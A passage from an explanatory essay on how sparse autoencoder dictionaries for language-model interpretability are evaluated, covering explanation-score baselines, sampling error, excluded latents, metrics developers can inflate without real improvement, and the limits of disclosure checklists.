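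Training these baselines is practical for one new design but takes a lot of compute for a large release. Three baselines for each of the Qwen-Scope dictionaries would mean 1,632 more training runs. Korznikov and colleagues needed 12 GPU-hours per run for a small Gemma model. At that rate, the additional runs would take almost 20,000 GPU-hours, and some of the Qwen models are much bigger. A developer could reasonably train baselines for one layer of each model and say so.

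Chen's proposal requires far fewer resources. The developer reports each score beside the best score that any rule gets on the same items without using the descriptions. A score counts as evidence about the descriptions only if it beats this baseline and shuffling the descriptions lowers it to the baseline or below. Of the results described earlier, Neuronpedia's fuzzing scores for GPT-2 fail the first condition, while Jev's simulation scores on natural text meet both.

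The requirement's weak point is that developers choose the rules. Chen wants them to name the rules in advance, because a rule found by searching through the data will look better than it is. But a developer who names only rules that are sure to do badly will always pass. The requirement would work better if a benchmark's maintainers set the rules for everyone.

### How much a sample shows

None of the three proposals asks directly how many latents the developer scored. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen latents passes some threshold, the 95% interval for the share of all eligible latents is about

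$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 70% of 100 latents pass, the interval is ±9 points, so the true share probably lies between 61% and 79%. With 1,000 latents, the interval is ±3 points. Korznikov and colleagues found that roughly 30% of 200 latents scored high with a frozen encoder, which gives an interval of about ±6 points. When two dictionaries are sampled separately, the interval for the difference between them is about 1.4 times as wide, or ±13 points with 100 latents each.

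The size of the dictionary hardly affects these intervals, so a sample of 1,000 latents estimates the average of a million almost as well as it estimates the average of 16,000. The sample is much less useful for finding rare faults. If none of the 1,000 has a certain fault, up to about 0.3% of all latents could still have it, which is 3,000 latents in a dictionary of a million.

The formula covers only latents that had a chance of being in the sample. Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 latents, of which 20,000 are dead, 30,000 fire too rarely to score and 50,000 are eligible. A developer samples 1,000 eligible latents, and 70% pass. Reporting that "70% of latents have accurate descriptions" would overstate the result, because the 70% applies only to the eligible half. For the whole dictionary, the developer has evidence that about 35% pass. If all the rare latents would also pass, the figure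 would be 65%.

So the exclusions leave a range of 30 points, while sampling error adds only a point or two on either side. Scoring more latents would reduce only the sampling error, so the developer has to publish the number of latents in each group, and ideally the rules for assigning them. Sometimes the exclusions are harmless. At most 1% of latents were dead in the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues scored, so leaving those out could barely change their results.

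### Improving a number without improving the dictionary

A developer can raise almost any one of these numbers on its own, sometimes by accident. Each case below has a second number that readers could use to detect the change.

| Published number | How to improve it alone | What would reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Include tokens on which one direction dominates | Explained variance outside that direction |
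| Explanation score | Score only common latents, or publish the best of several draws | The share of latents scored and the result of every draw |
| Dead fraction | Delete the dead latents | The number of live latents |
| Dense fraction | Penalise latents that fire above the threshold | All the firing frequencies |
| Absorption rate | Delete the latents that absorb a concept | How often the concept's own latents miss it |
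| Splitting rate | Demand a larger gain before counting a split | The F1 for each number of latents |

A developer can also choose which explanation score to publish. On Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues found that a Matryoshka SAE and a standard one differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by only 0.01 on fuzzing. A developer who computed both scores could present the two SAEs as clearly different or as equal. Naming the score before running the tests removes this choice.

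A statistic can improve for legitimate reasons and still be weak evidence that an SAE is better. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes an SAE for a physics model. The SAE had 286 dead latents when trained without an auxiliary loss and none when trained with it, but reconstruction was about as good in both cases. The revived latents may be useful, but the lower dead fraction does not show this. Explanation scores for the revived latents alone would be better evidence.

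A low dense fraction can also be misleading. McDougall and colleagues report that a strong penalty on frequent latents can leave no latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. But a latent that now fires on 9% no longer counts as dense, even if it is otherwise much the same. A plot of all the frequencies would show whether many latents sit just below the threshold.

Absorption rates are particularly easy to misread. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) counts a missed case as absorption only if another latent covers it. In its example, a latent fires on seven out of ten words starting with S and other latents cover the remaining three, so the absorption rate is 30%. If the developer deleted those other latents, nothing would cover the three words and the rate would fall to zero. The S latent would still miss 30% of its words, and the dictionary would be worse. The paper suggests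 that the score would reveal such a collapse, which contradicts its own definition.

Stopping training early can have a similar effect. In one comparison from *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE trained on only 5 million tokens had an absorption rate of about 11%, compared with 34% for the fully trained baseline. Their explanation scores were 0.66 and 0.68, so a reader could hardly have told the two SAEs apart from those scores. A reader would need to know how much text the developer trained on and how well the letter latents detect their letters. Chanin left absorption out of the benchmark audit because it diagnoses one fault and does not measure overall quality, and a disclosure should present it the same way.

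### Whether a checklist would help

Developers might fill in the forms and carry on as before. If a form required them only to confirm that they had considered dead latents, they could complete it by writing that the number was "negligible". A long list of required statistics also gives a developer more numbers to choose from when writing the summary that most people will read.

Careful researchers make mistakes on such forms too. The paper by Korznikov and colleagues, which is about weak evaluation, includes the standard checklist of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. One answer states that the appendix gives standard deviations across runs for all metrics, but a caption in the same paper says that the explanation scores come from a single run. The error is minor and does not affect the main results.

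Without the corpus, the draws and the scoring code, nobody can tell whether a difference between two scores comes from the SAEs. It is therefore better to ask for files than statements. Anyone who runs the code and looks at the texts can discover that an option in delphi does the reverse of what its name suggests, which they could not learn from a form. Stored answers, a list of the sampled latents and a script that computes the published average from them would replace many checklist items and make false statements much easier to catch.

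Developers could also keep the list short by disclosing only what readers need to check the claim being made. To check that the descriptions are accurate, readers need the scoring records and the result with shuffled descriptions. To check that the dictionary has a million latents in use, they need the number of live latents and the number of tokens used to count them. To check that one latent detects harmful requests, they need that latent's miss rate, which none of the three proposals includes.
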